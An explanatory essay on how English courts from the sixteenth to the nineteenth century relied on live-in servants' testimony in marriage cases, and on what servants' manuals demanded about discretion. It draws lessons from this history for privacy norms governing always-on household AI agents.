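# Servants' Testimony in Historical Divorce Courts and Discretion Norms for AI Agents in the Home

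## Who were the servants, what were the divorce courts, and what is an embedded AI agent?

From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, English courts that dealt with broken marriages relied heavily on the testimony of servants, paid domestic workers who lived in their employers' houses. Servants knew who visited and who stayed the night. Employers expected them to keep such things private, but when a marriage failed, the courts expected them to tell everything under oath. These conflicting demands left a large body of testimony and a long dispute over when someone who lives with a family may repeat what happens in it.

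In 2026 technology companies began to offer AI agents that work round the clock for their users, with access to messages, calendars and accounts. Like a servant, such an agent can pass on a family matter, whether by accident, under a court order or to prevent harm. How much the servants' history can teach about these agents depends on who the servants were, what the courts needed from them, and what an agent can see and do.

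### Service as a stage of life

In early modern England, roughly 1500 to 1750, service was something most people did while young. *Female Servants in Early Modern England* (Mansell 2024) cites a figure from Ann Kussmaul's earlier study of farm servants that about 60 per cent of 15- to 24-year-olds worked as servants. Teenagers left home, worked for another household in return for wages, bed and board, saved what they could, and left to marry. Historians call this pattern life-cycle service. It meant that a household's secrets were known to young people who had come from another family and would soon join a third.

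The pattern had many exceptions. Sybil Bevor, one of the women Mansell traces, was a forty-year-old widow with five children who hired herself out by the day and went home at night. Historians also disagree about how long life-cycle service lasted. Clegg (2015) reports, in a survey of the scholarship in *Good to Think with*, that service became more female and more of a working-class job in the later eighteenth century. A maid who gave evidence in 1840 probably had more years of service ahead of her than a farmer's daughter of 1640, and so more to lose if employers stopped trusting her.

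Most eighteenth-century servants, Clegg notes, worked in households that kept only one or two, rather than in great houses with a steward and a row of footmen. A single maid might scrub the floors, feed the pigs, wash the baby's linen and turn out the bedrooms. She lit the bedroom fire before the family got up and stood by the table while they talked over dinner. From the sheets she could tell who had been ill, who had miscarried and who had not slept alone. Many rooms opened directly into one another, with thin partitions between them, and a servant often slept in the employer's chamber or just outside it, partly for lack of space and partly for convenience. A maid near enough to hear her mistress call for a candle in the night could also hear what else went on in the room. Richer families could not summon a servant from a distance until wired bells came into use in the eighteenth century.

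A letter from seventeenth-century Maine, which Clegg reprints, shows how close the quarters could be. In it, John Winter, a farmer, defends his wife for beating their maid, Pryssylla. He wrote that the maid had shared a good feather bed with his daughter for more than a year. He also listed her faults at length, and Clegg suspects that he was worried about "yll reports", since Pryssylla had already written home that she had to sleep on goatskins. Employers everywhere had that worry, and it was a theme of servants' manuals.

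Servants also learned things outdoors. In 1595 Matilda Bates was up an apple tree in her master's orchard when she heard two neighbours quarrelling by the river, one of them apparently calling the other a whore. The case reached a church court. Mansell found more than 1,000 women in service in church-court testimony from 1532 to 1649, and objects to treating them as if they were confined to the kitchen. They washed clothes at the river, sat up with sick neighbours and belonged to the local networks of news and gossip, where they could pass on what they had seen and heard.

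### Four ways to end a marriage, or half end it

Until 1858, the Church of England's courts had jurisdiction over marriage. They could annul a marriage that had been invalid from the start, for instance because the couple were too closely related or the husband was impotent. Most couples who went to court instead sought a separation from bed and board, which Capern describes in *Adultery and Impotence as Literary Spectacle in the Divorce Debates and Tracts*. This order let husband and wife live apart but not remarry. Contemporaries often called it a divorce, which confuses modern readers.

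A spouse who wanted a separation had to prove adultery or cruelty. Cruelty broadly meant violence, or a threat of it, that made living together dangerous. Adultery rarely had an eyewitness, so judges accepted inference from circumstances such as a locked door or a disordered bed, provided that these pointed firmly to adultery. They would not normally convict on a single witness's unsupported word. Capern observes that when wives sued over violence, the court frequently disapproved more of the husband's adultery than of the beatings. A maid's account of who had been in the husband's bed could therefore matter even when the case was about his violence.

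Each side's lawyers drew up questions in advance, a court official put them to the witness in private, and a clerk wrote down the answers. These sworn written answers were called depositions, and the judge decided the case from them. The genealogy company Findmypast publishes an index of more than 3,000 depositions taken between 1700 and 1713 in the London Consistory Court, the bishop's court for the capital. Slightly over half of the witnesses were women. Findmypast adds that lawyers often called cooks and chambermaids when the couple were gentry.

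A husband could also bring a civil suit, called criminal conversation, for damages against the man he accused of sleeping with his wife. A wife had no such claim against her husband's mistress. The husband had to prove a valid marriage and the adultery, and the jury then set the damages. Morton (2007), a former solicitor writing in the *Law Gazette*, gives awards as high as £15,000, and one of £5,000 in 1802 that the jury decided without leaving the box. A husband who had tolerated the affair could expect little. In one of the last such cases, in 1857, the jury believed the evidence of adultery but decided that the husband had put up with it, and awarded him a farthing.

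In criminal conversation suits, servants testified in public rather than in a private room. They spoke aloud in front of a jury, counsel cross-examined them, and reporters took notes. In the farthing case, a serving girl named Maria Taylor told the court that she had seen the pair fall out of bed together, and the spectators laughed.

Neither suit allowed remarriage, which required an Act of Parliament. In 1551 the Marquis of Northampton obtained an Act that dissolved his first marriage and legalised his second. Mary I had it undone two years later and, as Capern recounts, it came back into force under Elizabeth I. Divorce by private Act, a statute for one named couple, became a regular procedure only after Lord Roos obtained permission to remarry in 1670. Parliament then passed a little over three hundred such Acts before 1857, only four of them for wives. A husband had to prove his wife's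 adultery, while the four successful wives had all proved something worse, such as incest or bigamy. From 1798 the House of Lords required the petitioner to have a church-court separation already, and it usually looked for a verdict against the lover as well. The Lords then heard witnesses in person, so a chambermaid in a rich man's case could give the same evidence three times, first to a clerk, then to a jury and finally to the Lords.

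The Matrimonial Causes Act 1857 replaced most of this system. It moved marriage cases from the church courts to a new secular Divorce Court, which opened in January 1858 and could dissolve a marriage outright. It also abolished criminal conversation, though a husband could still claim damages from the lover within the divorce suit. A husband had to prove only adultery, while a wife also had to prove a further wrong, such as incest, bigamy, cruelty or two years' desertion. This inequality lasted until 1923. Separation without the right to remarry continued as judicial separation. Witnesses now usually testified aloud in open court, so a much wider range of households faced the publicity once attached to rich husbands' damages suits.

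### Why the husband and wife could not testify

The couple and the lover knew most about an adultery, but for most of this period they could not testify about it. The common-law courts barred anyone with a stake in a case from giving evidence, on the theory that self-interest would tempt them to lie. This rule excluded both the husband who sued for criminal conversation and the lover he sued. A related rule excluded the wife, because the law treated spouses as one person and the courts feared that testimony by one against the other would harm the marriage.

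The church courts reached much the same result in a different way. Husband and wife set out their stories in written allegations, which other people then had to prove. A couple who both wanted to part could agree that one of them would confess, so the church's canons of 1604 forbade judges to grant a separation on the parties' confession alone and required them to establish the truth through witnesses. *Sex, proof and suspicion* (Turner, 2002) lists the people whose words made up these suits, including husbands and wives, household servants, kin and neighbours. Proof had to come from people other than the couple, and of these only the servants had been in the house at night.

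Parliament dismantled the bar slowly, and adultery was the last piece to go:

| Year | Reform |
|---|---|
| 1851 | Parties to most civil suits may testify; suits arising from adultery remain an exception |
| 1853 | Husbands and wives of the parties may testify too, with the same exception |
| 1857 | The new Divorce Court may examine the spouse who brings the petition |
| 1859 | In a wife's suit for divorce, both spouses may testify about cruelty or desertion |
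| 1869 | Both spouses may testify in suits arising from adultery |

Before 1869, a husband without servants' evidence often had no case. The change that year at least let him testify himself, though witnesses still did not have to answer questions about their own adultery unless they had already given evidence denying it. Servants' prominence in these courts therefore owed much to a rule of evidence and less to any belief that maids made especially good witnesses. Servants also had no privilege, the legal right to keep confidential communications out of evidence.

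### What an embedded AI agent is

An embedded AI agent is an AI system that is continuously present in a household through devices or accounts, has a memory, and can act for the people who live there. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no record is not an embedded agent, and neither is a camera that only records. The provider is the company that runs the agent and usually stores its records.

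Two products from late 2026 fit this description. OpenAI launched Dots in September and, on 2 December, opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. Users can choose from more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples. A dot detects that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund claim once the user approves. To detect such changes without prompting, it has to read the household's bills and receipts all the time.

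A new dot starts out knowing little. In *OpenAI's Dots*, an early hands-on account, Voorhees (2026) found that his dot could use only its own cloud computer and the tools he had allowed, and that it asked for more permissions as tasks came up. He found the requests natural and was soon comfortable granting more, including the use of his own Mac. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that by December dots could also sign in to websites through a password manager. Users do consent under this design, but they grant permissions gradually and may never review everything they have allowed.

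Meta's agent, Muse, came out in the United States in the same month as Dots. It keeps working after the user closes the app. It can browse, fill in forms, negotiate a bill and, with the user's permission, read and send email. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) stresses that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, shows a full log of its actions, and will forget a particular fact on request. Meta also advertises that Muse can act on a detail the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, though the friend has not agreed to this. Meta promises a later version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that the ordinary version has no such guarantee. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta has also shown a keychain-sized device for talking to Muse and plans to put Muse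 into smart glasses. It also reports that some security specialists advise against giving Muse this much access.

Both products belong to one person's account. They don't answer to a family as a household servant would, but one person's inbox and calendar hold a good deal about everybody else at home. Amazon's Alexa speakers are shared, but by default they save what they pick up to a single account, including background noise and conversations recorded after an accidental activation. Anyone with the password can listen. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, point out that this might be a child, a grandchild or whoever helps with the technology. The five older people they interviewed, who were getting used to such devices, did not know who could see their data. The sample is tiny, but the default settings are the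 same for everyone.

### Three kinds of disclosure, and a way to judge them

Discretion, for a servant or an agent, means not passing on what one learns in a household without good reason. The hard part is deciding what counts as a good reason, and it helps to separate three situations.

Casual disclosure is passing on a family matter in ordinary talk or routine work, with no order and no emergency. Pryssylla's letter home is one example, and an agent entering a clinic appointment in a calendar that the whole family can read is another. Compelled disclosure is giving information because a court or other authority orders it, as when a chambermaid answers the examiner's questions or a provider hands over stored records. Protective disclosure is telling someone outside a confidence, unasked, to prevent serious harm, as when a footman runs for the constable because his master is beating his mistress.

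Some disclosures are hard to classify. If a maid, unasked, told her master that his wife had a lover, these definitions would make her disclosure casual, because no court had ordered it and nobody was in danger. Many masters would have called it protective, since they considered a doubtful heir a very serious harm. The definitions do not settle this disagreement, but they make clear that it is about what counts as harm and to whom.

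For judging whether a given disclosure was proper, much of the research on AI and privacy uses contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. It holds that privacy is kept when information flows by the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Secrecy as such is not the test. Cuadra and colleagues, who built their interviews on the theory, describe each flow of information by five parameters. Suppose that a maid has learned from the laundry that her mistress is pregnant. She tells the midwife, and later a neighbour:

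| Parameter | Telling the midwife | Telling the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The maid | The maid |
| Recipient | The midwife | The neighbour |
| Subject | The mistress | The mistress |
| Type of information | A pregnancy | A pregnancy |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, so that the midwife can give care | As news, with no limit on repeating it |

Three of the five rows are the same for both conversations, but almost anyone at the time would have called the first part of the maid's job and the second a betrayal. A rule that only sorted facts into secret and not secret would treat the two alike. The condition of transfer explains much of the difference. In the seventeenth century a midwife's licence came with an oath not to speak of her business before men unless great need forced her to, so both women knew that what the maid told her was restricted. If the mistress had asked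 the maid to take the news next door, the second conversation would have been proper too. If the recipient were a judge and the condition of transfer a court order, the same sentence about the pregnancy would be evidence.

The theory depends on settled norms, but members of a household stop agreeing on its norms when a marriage is failing. If the mistress wants to keep her husband in ignorance and he thinks he has a right to know, we can use the five parameters to describe the quarrel exactly, but not to decide who is right. With AI agents, the norms are also still forming. Cuadra and colleagues note that privacy norms can shift when a technology creates a new social setting. A kitchen where an agent is always listening, or an inbox that an agent is always reading, is a fairly new setting.

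## What were servants told to keep quiet about, and who enforced it?

Young servants could learn discretion from printed manuals, along with how to clean silver, lay a cloth and carry a baby. Bertuccioli (2013), in a thesis on *A Present for a Servant-Maid*, traces these manuals back to William Gouge's *Of Domestical Duties* of 1622. She places their peak between the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, when demand for servants was high and moralists feared that servants were becoming too independent.

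Publishers often expected employers to buy servants' manuals. Taylor's *The Present of a Mistress to a Young Servant*, which reached its sixth edition in 1819, began with a note to ladies who might give the book to their maids. The Boston publishers of Roberts's *The House Servant's Directory* (1827) urged dissatisfied employers to give a copy to every house servant, although Roberts was himself a servant who had worked in England, France and the United States. The manuals are good evidence of what employers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what servants did.

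### Not even trifles

In *A Present for a Servant Maid* (1743), republished by the Ex-classics Project in the *Self-Help Omnibus* (2026), the novelist Eliza Haywood told maids never to repeat even the smallest thing that happened in the house. A remark that seemed harmless to a maid might matter a great deal to the people concerned. Prying people might also combine it with what others had said and guess something that no single speaker had told them.

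Suppose a maid mentions at the grocer's that she has been airing the spare bed. The grocer has already heard from a coachman that the family has no guests. He can now guess that the husband and wife are sleeping apart, though neither servant told him so.

Haywood added two reasons that concerned the maid herself. If people caught her repeating small things, they would not trust her with large ones, and she had nothing to gain by talking. Haywood's closing advice was milder than her opening ban. She asked maids to be "extremely circumspect" in how they mentioned the family's temper, money or behaviour, which allows that maids would sometimes mention these things.

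In *The Footman's Guide*, Williams told footmen not to talk about the household to outsiders, and also not to discuss the family's affairs with the other servants. Under this rule, a footman troubled by something he had seen could not talk it over even with the cook.

### What the maid did when she knew the answer

Dinner was the hardest test, because a servant who waited at table had to listen. Roberts told the waiter to stand about a yard behind the person at the foot of the table and to keep his "eyes and ears open", so that he could supply bread or sauce before a shy guest had to ask. Patmore, in *The Servant's Behaviour Book* (1859), which she published as "Mrs. Motherly", likewise expected the maid to have overheard who wanted soup and who wanted fish. But the maid was not to show that she had heard anything else. Her instructions cover four situations:

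| What happens at dinner | What the maid does |
|---|---|
| Someone tells a funny story | She does not smile or seem to notice |
| Everyone wonders whether it was the baker or the butcher who was run over, and she knows | She stays silent |
| Someone asks her directly | She answers modestly, in as few words as possible |
| A guest wonders whether he has missed his coach, and she is certain that he has not | She may go to her mistress and tell her in a low voice |

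In the last case the guest needs the information, but the maid gives it only to her mistress, who can then decide whether to pass it on. Patmore reasoned that the maid might have misunderstood the conversation, and that the question might be "best left unanswered". The hostess might want the guest to stay the night, or he might want a polite excuse to stay. The maid cannot know, and by speaking up she would spoil their chance to arrange it.

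She also says very little. In the book's example, she reports only that the coach has not gone and does not pass until nine o'clock. Elsewhere in the book, a nursemaid recounts a walk past the Red Lion and a remark by Master Willy before reporting that Miss Fanny's boots need mending, which is all her mistress wanted to hear.

The maid may interrupt dinner with news about the coach because it would be useless an hour later. She should save ordinary household business, such as the baker and the butcher, for when her mistress is in the kitchen or the bedroom. If something can't wait and there is company, she asks from the door to speak to her mistress, who comes out to her. She must not ask questions in front of strangers.

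None of the facts in these examples is a secret. Anyone in the village could have told the guest when the coach left. In the terms of contextual integrity, the rule specifies who may receive information and under what condition, whether or not the information is private. The rule was easy to follow because a girl new to service did not have to judge what was sensitive. It also meant that everything she noticed at table went through one person, which worked well as long as that person had nothing to hide.

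### The character

A mistress could dismiss a maid for talking too much, even if the maid had given nothing away. Patmore knew a lady whose maid kept starting conversations in the drawing room but, as far as the story goes, revealed no secrets. The lady began picking up a book before she rang the bell, hoping the girl would take the hint, and eventually dismissed her. The girl left two more good places within a few months and went to work for a small shopkeeper.

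A live-in servant who was dismissed lost her home as well as her wages, and she risked losing her "character", the reference she needed for her next job. Haywood warned that no mistress worth serving would hire a maid without one. Roberts called a servant's character his "whole fortune through life" and thought it natural that employers inquired closely, since their own servants had robbed so many of them. English law did not require an employer to give a character, and a refusal could do as much damage as a bad report.

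Roberts begged servants to be careful what they said about one another, because a careless word could deprive a colleague of his living. He also advised them to be polite to visitors, whose good word might be useful one day.

Employers did not always use this power. Taylor complained that mistresses hid their servants' faults out of pity, and thought servants would soon behave better if mistresses told the truth. She relied at least as much on rewards. Only a servant who stayed for years could expect the family's help in sickness and distress. Her model servant was Lydia Miller, a labourer's daughter who went to London at about sixteen and stayed with one family for twenty years. Lydia refused to listen to stories against her employers and resented an injury to them as if it were her own.

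### Keeping servants out of earshot

Employers also took their own precautions. According to the John Jay Homestead, a historic house in New York State, the presence of waiters had inhibited conversation at fashionable English parties because people believed that servants listened for secrets to use for blackmail or sell to professional blackmailers. By the late 1730s, cabinet-makers had responded with the dumb-waiter, a stand that replaced the human waiter. It is much harder to establish how many servants really were blackmailers than to show that people feared them.

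Another precaution was to send the servants out, which let the diners talk over the wine in private. Patmore told the maid to set out the dessert, make up the fire and leave. Roberts told the waiter to serve any ice cream, carry out the dirty things and shut the door gently behind him. A plate in *The Footman's Guide* shows a dessert table with no servants because, according to the caption, they leave the room once dessert is served. Patmore treated leaving simply as the end of the maid's work, so the custom does not prove that diners were worried about being overheard.

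Poorer households had some of this privacy without trying. A lone servant had to go down between courses to dish up the next, and the master rang when he wanted her. A family with two or three servants could keep one in the room for most of the meal, and so had less time to itself.

The bell worked in a similar way through the rest of the day. A servant who could hear a bell did not need to stay within earshot of a voice. Roberts wanted bells answered before they rang twice, but answering did not always mean walking in. Patmore told the maid to tap at a bedroom door and wait outside for her orders, even though the bell had summoned her, because the person inside might be "engaged in some way" that would make a sudden entrance awkward. It was better to tap twenty times too often than once too seldom. She could go straight into sitting rooms, which counted as public.

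There is less evidence for two other precautions often associated with grand houses, back stairs and speaking French. Back stairs kept servants away from the family, but they also kept coal and slops out of sight, so a second staircase is poor evidence of a fear of eavesdropping. In the small households that Patmore had in mind, everyone used the same stairs, and a maid who met a lady on them went back to the landing or stood aside. The catchphrase *pas devant les domestiques*, "not in front of the servants", suggests that some families switched to French, but not how many. Patmore apparently thought English was enough, because she assured her readers that they would find their mistress's conversation dull and would not understand many of the words.

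None of these measures did anything about the evidence that a maid found when she made the beds.

### How talk got out anyway

Most of the leaks the manuals describe began on an errand. A maid on her way to the shops might meet someone who knew her last employers and had, in Haywood's words, "a thousand things to tell" about what had happened since she left. Idle people also hung about at chandlers' shops (which sold groceries and candles) and some markets, questioning maids about their jobs. Some offered to find the maids better jobs and hoped to be invited to the house while the master and mistress were out, which could lead to a burglary.

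Servants had their own reasons to talk. Williams complained that too many of them told all they knew, and sometimes much more, and tried to learn all they could in return. In his account, servants traded secrets, so a footman who kept his employer's had little to offer for anyone else's. Taylor described a more ordinary motive. A maid scolded by her mistress would complain to the first gossiping neighbour she met.

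Servants could also expose a family when they looked for their next job, because an applicant had to explain why she had left her last place. Taylor conceded that some servants would find it hard to give the real reason, and asked them at least not to lie. She wrote that mistresses, too, had "characters at stake", and that discharged servants had given some places such a bad name that the mistress had trouble filling them again.

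Gossip gave servants some of the information about employers that a character gave employers about servants. Haywood herself told maids to find out about a place before accepting it, because some richly furnished houses with respectable-looking mistresses were brothels. Their agents met the country waggons at inns and hired pretty girls in the name of some person of rank. A girl who refused was locked up, threatened and eventually forced. Few people would know more about such a house than a maid who had worked there, but she could not warn newcomers without breaking the rule against repeating what happened in the house.

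Taylor also told, with approval, a story in which talking outside the house did some good. Susan Gardener quarrelled with her mistress, walked out without notice and called on a neighbour on her way home, expecting sympathy. The neighbour told her she had been foolish and offered to go back with her and plead for her. The mistress forgave Susan, who kept the place until she married. Susan had told an outsider about a household quarrel, which Haywood's rule forbade, but the neighbour used the information to mend it. Taylor advised girls to befriend neighbours like this one and avoid those who encouraged their discontent. This advice seems more realistic than a total ban for a girl of sixteen living among strangers.

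### When a servant was supposed to speak

Servants were expected to report some kinds of wrongdoing despite their duty of silence. Haywood wrote that a maid who found a fellow servant guilty of "flagrant injustice" that threatened her employers' lives or property had to tell them, or she would share in the crime. She had to be sure of her facts first, since an accusation she could not prove would turn the whole household against her. Taylor wanted servants to report dishonesty among the extra help who came in by the day, even if this caused resentment. According to a note that Roberts included, fear of being called a tell-tale had led many good servants to ignore fraud, and a bystander who could have prevented a felony was as guilty as the felon. A young footman would not have known that this last claim overstated the law, which treated merely concealing a felony as a lesser offence.

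Haywood made another exception for children. If a child fell in her care, the maid had to say so at once, even if she was to blame and could see no injury. If the mistress was out, the maid should run to "some skilful person" and have the child examined. When the son of an alderman Haywood knew was six weeks old, his nurse fell while carrying him downstairs. She undressed him and found nothing wrong. Weeks later a surgeon discovered that his back was broken, too late to treat it, and he never walked without crutches. The advice to fetch help is a clear case of protective disclosure, since a delay could cripple the child.

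These duties protected the employer's life, property or children. The advice changed when the employer was doing wrong. Roberts told servants with an unjust master to work honestly and be patient, like Jacob in the Bible, whose master Laban changed his wages ten times in twenty years. He thought it was better to be the oppressed than the oppressor. Taylor relates that before Lydia Miller found her good place, she worked for a wife who drank and a husband who stormed and swore, and she looked for another job.

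Servants who put up with a bad master kept his secrets, and so did those who quietly left him. Neither course helped a wife or child who had to stay, though some servants exposed violence when a case came to court. Patmore did not address this problem. She deliberately left honesty and truthfulness out of her book on manners, though she called them a thousand times more valuable than anything in it. Her rules for the dinner table should not be read as advice to hide a crime. Servants also had a legal duty to testify, and no manual could release them from it.

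### A professional virtue, or the price of a job?

The rule of discretion can be read as a professional ethic. Haywood's main reasons would apply just as well to a doctor's receptionist, who cannot always tell which facts matter or what others could infer from them. Roberts wrote about waiting at table with evident pride and compared a good waiter to "a first rate mechanic". Williams wrote that a lad could earn the family's confidence and that it would bring him promotion. Even Patmore, who was much concerned with rank, argued that her rules did not single servants out, since government clerks observed the same reserve towards their superiors, and dukes towards a king.

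A less flattering reading is that servants kept quiet because talking was too risky. Some of the best evidence for this also comes from Roberts. In a closing address to heads of families, he assured them that he had tried to impress on servants that "might is right" and that employers could change any rule as they pleased. He then asked, very humbly, that servants under strict surveillance at least be treated as fellow beings.

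Many of the rules also had little to do with privacy. Patmore objected to a maid who told her master that "the blinds are down at Anderson's" because the maid had left out the "Mr", and he would suppose that she spoke of his house in the same way next door. Patmore did not mind the report on the neighbour's blinds.

Employers did not owe servants the same discretion. Patmore entertained her readers with the awkward habits of girls who had worked in her house, such as Anna, who scratched her head when spoken to. Taylor said that most of her characters were real and that some were still alive. A story about a mistress who drank counted as a moral example in a book for young servants, though it would have been gossip if a maid had told it to the neighbours.

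The two readings differ over a servant who has lost her place. If silence is a duty, she still owes it, but if she kept quiet only for the sake of her character, a bad reference leaves her little reason to continue. The discharged servants who spoke ill of their old places fit the second reading, although we have only Taylor's word that their stories were false, and she wrote as a mistress. Lydia Miller's loyalty, if the portrait is fair, came from affection as much as from need.

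A professional's duty of confidence normally gives way when silence would let a client seriously harm someone else. Roberts warned servants not to ignore a colleague's fraud, yet advised them to bear an unjust master with patience. That difference is hard to explain as professional ethics. Servants had good reasons to be discreet, but the people who enforced the rule of discretion were also the people whose secrets it protected.

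## Could a servant refuse to testify?

An English servant who had promised to keep a family's secrets still had to reveal them if a court summoned her. If she refused, the court could shut her out of church and eventually have her imprisoned.

### Summons, questions and penalties

A church court summoned witnesses with a document called a compulsory, which gave the time and place to appear. According to the University of York's *What are cause papers?*, a guide to the church courts at York, witnesses usually had to travel to the city and received their expenses. A local clergyman could question the very old or the sick at home. The court accepted only witnesses over fourteen.

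After the servant took the oath, an examiner read out the claims one side hoped to prove and asked what she knew about each. If a husband had alleged that his wife and a lodger bolted the parlour door one Sunday in March, the maid had to say whether she had tried the door that day. The judge read the answers afterwards, as the University of Saskatchewan's *Understanding Depositions* explains. The other side's lawyers could not cross-examine the maid, but they could give the examiner a list of extra questions, called interrogatories, often including whether anyone had offered her a bribe.

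The examination was private, but once all the witnesses had answered, an official read their depositions aloud in court and handed out copies, so a mistress could study exactly what her maid had said about her. Her lawyers could then object to the maid as a witness. A judge could discount evidence from paupers, vagabonds, known enemies of the other side, and servants of the party who had called them. The suspicion of servants went back to Roman law, which distrusted witnesses whom a party could order about. The objection didn't help a servant who wanted to avoid testifying, because only the opposing party could raise it, and only after she had given her evidence. The judge could also overrule it.

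A witness who ignored the summons committed contumacy, the church lawyers' term for defying a court. According to the University of York's *Glossary*, the usual penalty was the lesser form of excommunication, which barred the offender from services, communion and Christian burial. The greater form also cut her off from the company of other Christians. If she held out for forty days, the bishop could report her to the royal Chancery, and the sheriff could then imprison her until she submitted. The UK Parliament's *Ecclesiastical Courts Act 1813* removed excommunication from this procedure. The judge instead declared the offender in contempt and notified Chancery within ten days, and the sheriff held her until she obeyed and paid the costs of her detention.

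The common-law courts, which heard suits for criminal conversation, summoned witnesses by a writ called a subpoena. As William Blackstone described it in his *Commentaries* in 1768, the witness had to lay aside every excuse and come to the trial, or forfeit £100 to the Crown. Under an Elizabethan statute, a witness who stayed away also owed £10 to the party who had wanted the evidence, plus compensation for whatever he lost without it. A housemaid might earn £6 or £7 a year. She did not have to attend until someone offered her reasonable travelling expenses, unless she lived in London and the trial was there too.

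A judge could imprison a servant who was in court but would not take the oath or answer a proper question. She could decline to answer if the truth would expose her to punishment, but this rule did not protect the family. An order from her employer was no excuse, and an employer who tried to keep a witness away committed an offence. The new Divorce Court later used subpoenas too.

The system had one large gap, because courts in these private suits did not seek out witnesses themselves. A servant had to testify only if the husband or wife called her, so a secret could stay hidden throughout a lawsuit if both preferred silence. The most famous English ruling on professional confidences arose from a suit of this kind.

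### The duchess, the maid and the surgeon

*'The doubly-noble prisoner'* (Littleton, 2021) recounts the case of Elizabeth Chudleigh, who secretly married Augustus Hervey, a young naval officer, in 1744. By 1768 both wanted to be free, and she brought a church-court suit for jactitation, which asks the court to stop someone from falsely claiming to be the petitioner's spouse. Ann Cradock, who had been maid to Elizabeth's aunt, had seen the wedding. Hervey told Cradock that he would have to call her as a witness, but he never did. The court found no marriage proved, and Elizabeth married the Duke of Kingston in 1769. After the duke died, his nephew pursued her for bigamy.

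The peers tried her in Westminster Hall in April 1776. Her lawyers argued that the church court's sentence had settled the question and that the prosecution could not call witnesses to reopen it. According to the journal of the House of Lords, the judges accepted that such a sentence could be good evidence in a civil suit between the people it had bound. But it could not stop a criminal court from looking into the marriage, because the Crown had not been a party to the jactitation suit and had had no chance to examine witnesses in it. Ann Cradock therefore had to describe the wedding more than thirty years after it took place.

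The Duke of Richmond asked her whether she would have admitted the marriage if asked while it was still a secret. She answered that several people had asked, and that she had always denied it. She had done so to protect the couple, but now confirmed the marriage on oath. None of the peers who questioned her suggested that her earlier loyalty gave her a right to refuse to testify.

The next witness, Caesar Hawkins, the duchess's surgeon and friend, did claim something like a right. When the prosecution asked whether he knew from either party of a marriage between them, he replied that he did not know how far his professional honour allowed him to disclose what he had learned in confidence. To save the peers from adjourning to debate the question, Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, proposed an answer. He said that a surgeon had no privilege when a civil or criminal case depended on whether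 two people had married or a child had been born. *Medical Privilege* (Freedman, 1954) quotes him as adding that a surgeon who revealed such secrets voluntarily would be guilty of "a breach of honour, and of great indiscretion", but that nobody would ever think him indiscreet for telling them to a court that required him to.

No peer objected, and Hawkins answered. He said that both parties had told him they were man and wife, and that they had had a child, whom he had attended at least once. He could not give the date of the birth. If he had ever written it down, he said, he might have destroyed the note, because he usually destroyed useless papers that might be improper for anyone to find after his death. Viscount Barrington, a government minister and an old friend of the duchess, then pleaded his honour as a gentleman. The Lords told him that he was bound to answer too, and they went on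 to find the duchess guilty.

Mansfield's ruling left the ordinary duty of discretion intact. It condemned casual disclosure but excused compelled disclosure, so a maid could follow the advice in servants' manuals such as Haywood's, answer every question in court and still call herself discreet. She could also tell her next employer that she had had no choice but to testify, though the employer might not accept this.

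Maehle shows in *Preserving Confidentiality or Obstructing Justice?* that most English courts adopted the decision as a principle of common law, although one judge regretted in 1792 that doctors had no privilege. Scottish courts accepted it too, but in an 1851 case they also held that secrecy was part of a doctor's contract with his patient. A Scottish doctor who could be penalized for refusing to testify could therefore also be sued for revealing a patient's secrets outside court.

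### Why lawyers had a privilege and servants did not

A promise of secrecy did not excuse a servant from testifying, because the evidence was not the servant's to withhold. Harvard Wiki's *Privileges in General*, a commentary on the law of evidence, begins from the principle that the public is entitled to "every man's evidence". A husband and his valet could not agree to deprive the wife of what the valet knew. Otherwise, anyone planning an affair could prevent the servants from testifying by first swearing them to secrecy.

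Courts and legal writers applied the principle to people who worked for others. *Holmes v. Comegys*, reprinted in The Founders' Constitution, is a 1789 Pennsylvania ruling on whether a commercial agent could refuse to testify in a case against his principal. The judge, Shippen, thought it would be very dangerous to let him, and said that the courts were "too fond of getting at the truth" to excuse a witness who felt that speaking would be a breach of confidence. Simon Greenleaf, in his 1842 American treatise on evidence, denied any protection to confidential friends, clerks, bankers and stewards. Stewards were among the most senior servants in a great house, so a chambermaid could hardly expect to be excused.

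The best-known test for deciding who deserves a privilege came later, from the American scholar John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise first appeared in 1904. Lawyers still turn to it when someone proposes a new privilege, as some now do for conversations with AI. Wigmore laid down four conditions and required all of them. Freedman, a judge in Manitoba, applied them to doctors, and it is easy to do the same for servants:

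| Wigmore's condition | Doctors, according to Freedman | Live-in servants |
|---|---|---|
| People share the information in confidence that it will go no further | Rarely, since most patients will discuss their ailments with anyone | Sometimes, but servants saw or overheard much of what they knew |
| The relationship cannot work properly without this confidence | No, since English patients had managed without a privilege for centuries | No, since families went on hiring servants whom any court could summon |
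| The community wants to foster the relationship | Yes | Probably, at a time when so many young people spent years in service |
| Disclosure would damage the relationship more than it would help decide the case | Usually not | Not in adultery suits, which often had no other witnesses |

At best, servants meet only the third condition. The first matters more than it may seem to, because privileges of this kind cover communications. Such a privilege could cover a mistress telling her maid that she was in love with a captain, but not the maid finding the captain's glove in the bed. Much of servants' evidence was about gloves, sheets and locked doors, so even a generous privilege would have left courts free to ask about them.

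It was also unclear whose privilege it would be. The lawyer's privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. A servant worked for a household, and in a divorce suit the husband and wife were on opposite sides. A husband who wanted his footman to testify against his wife would have waived the privilege at once. If wives could have blocked such testimony, they could have prevented many of these suits.

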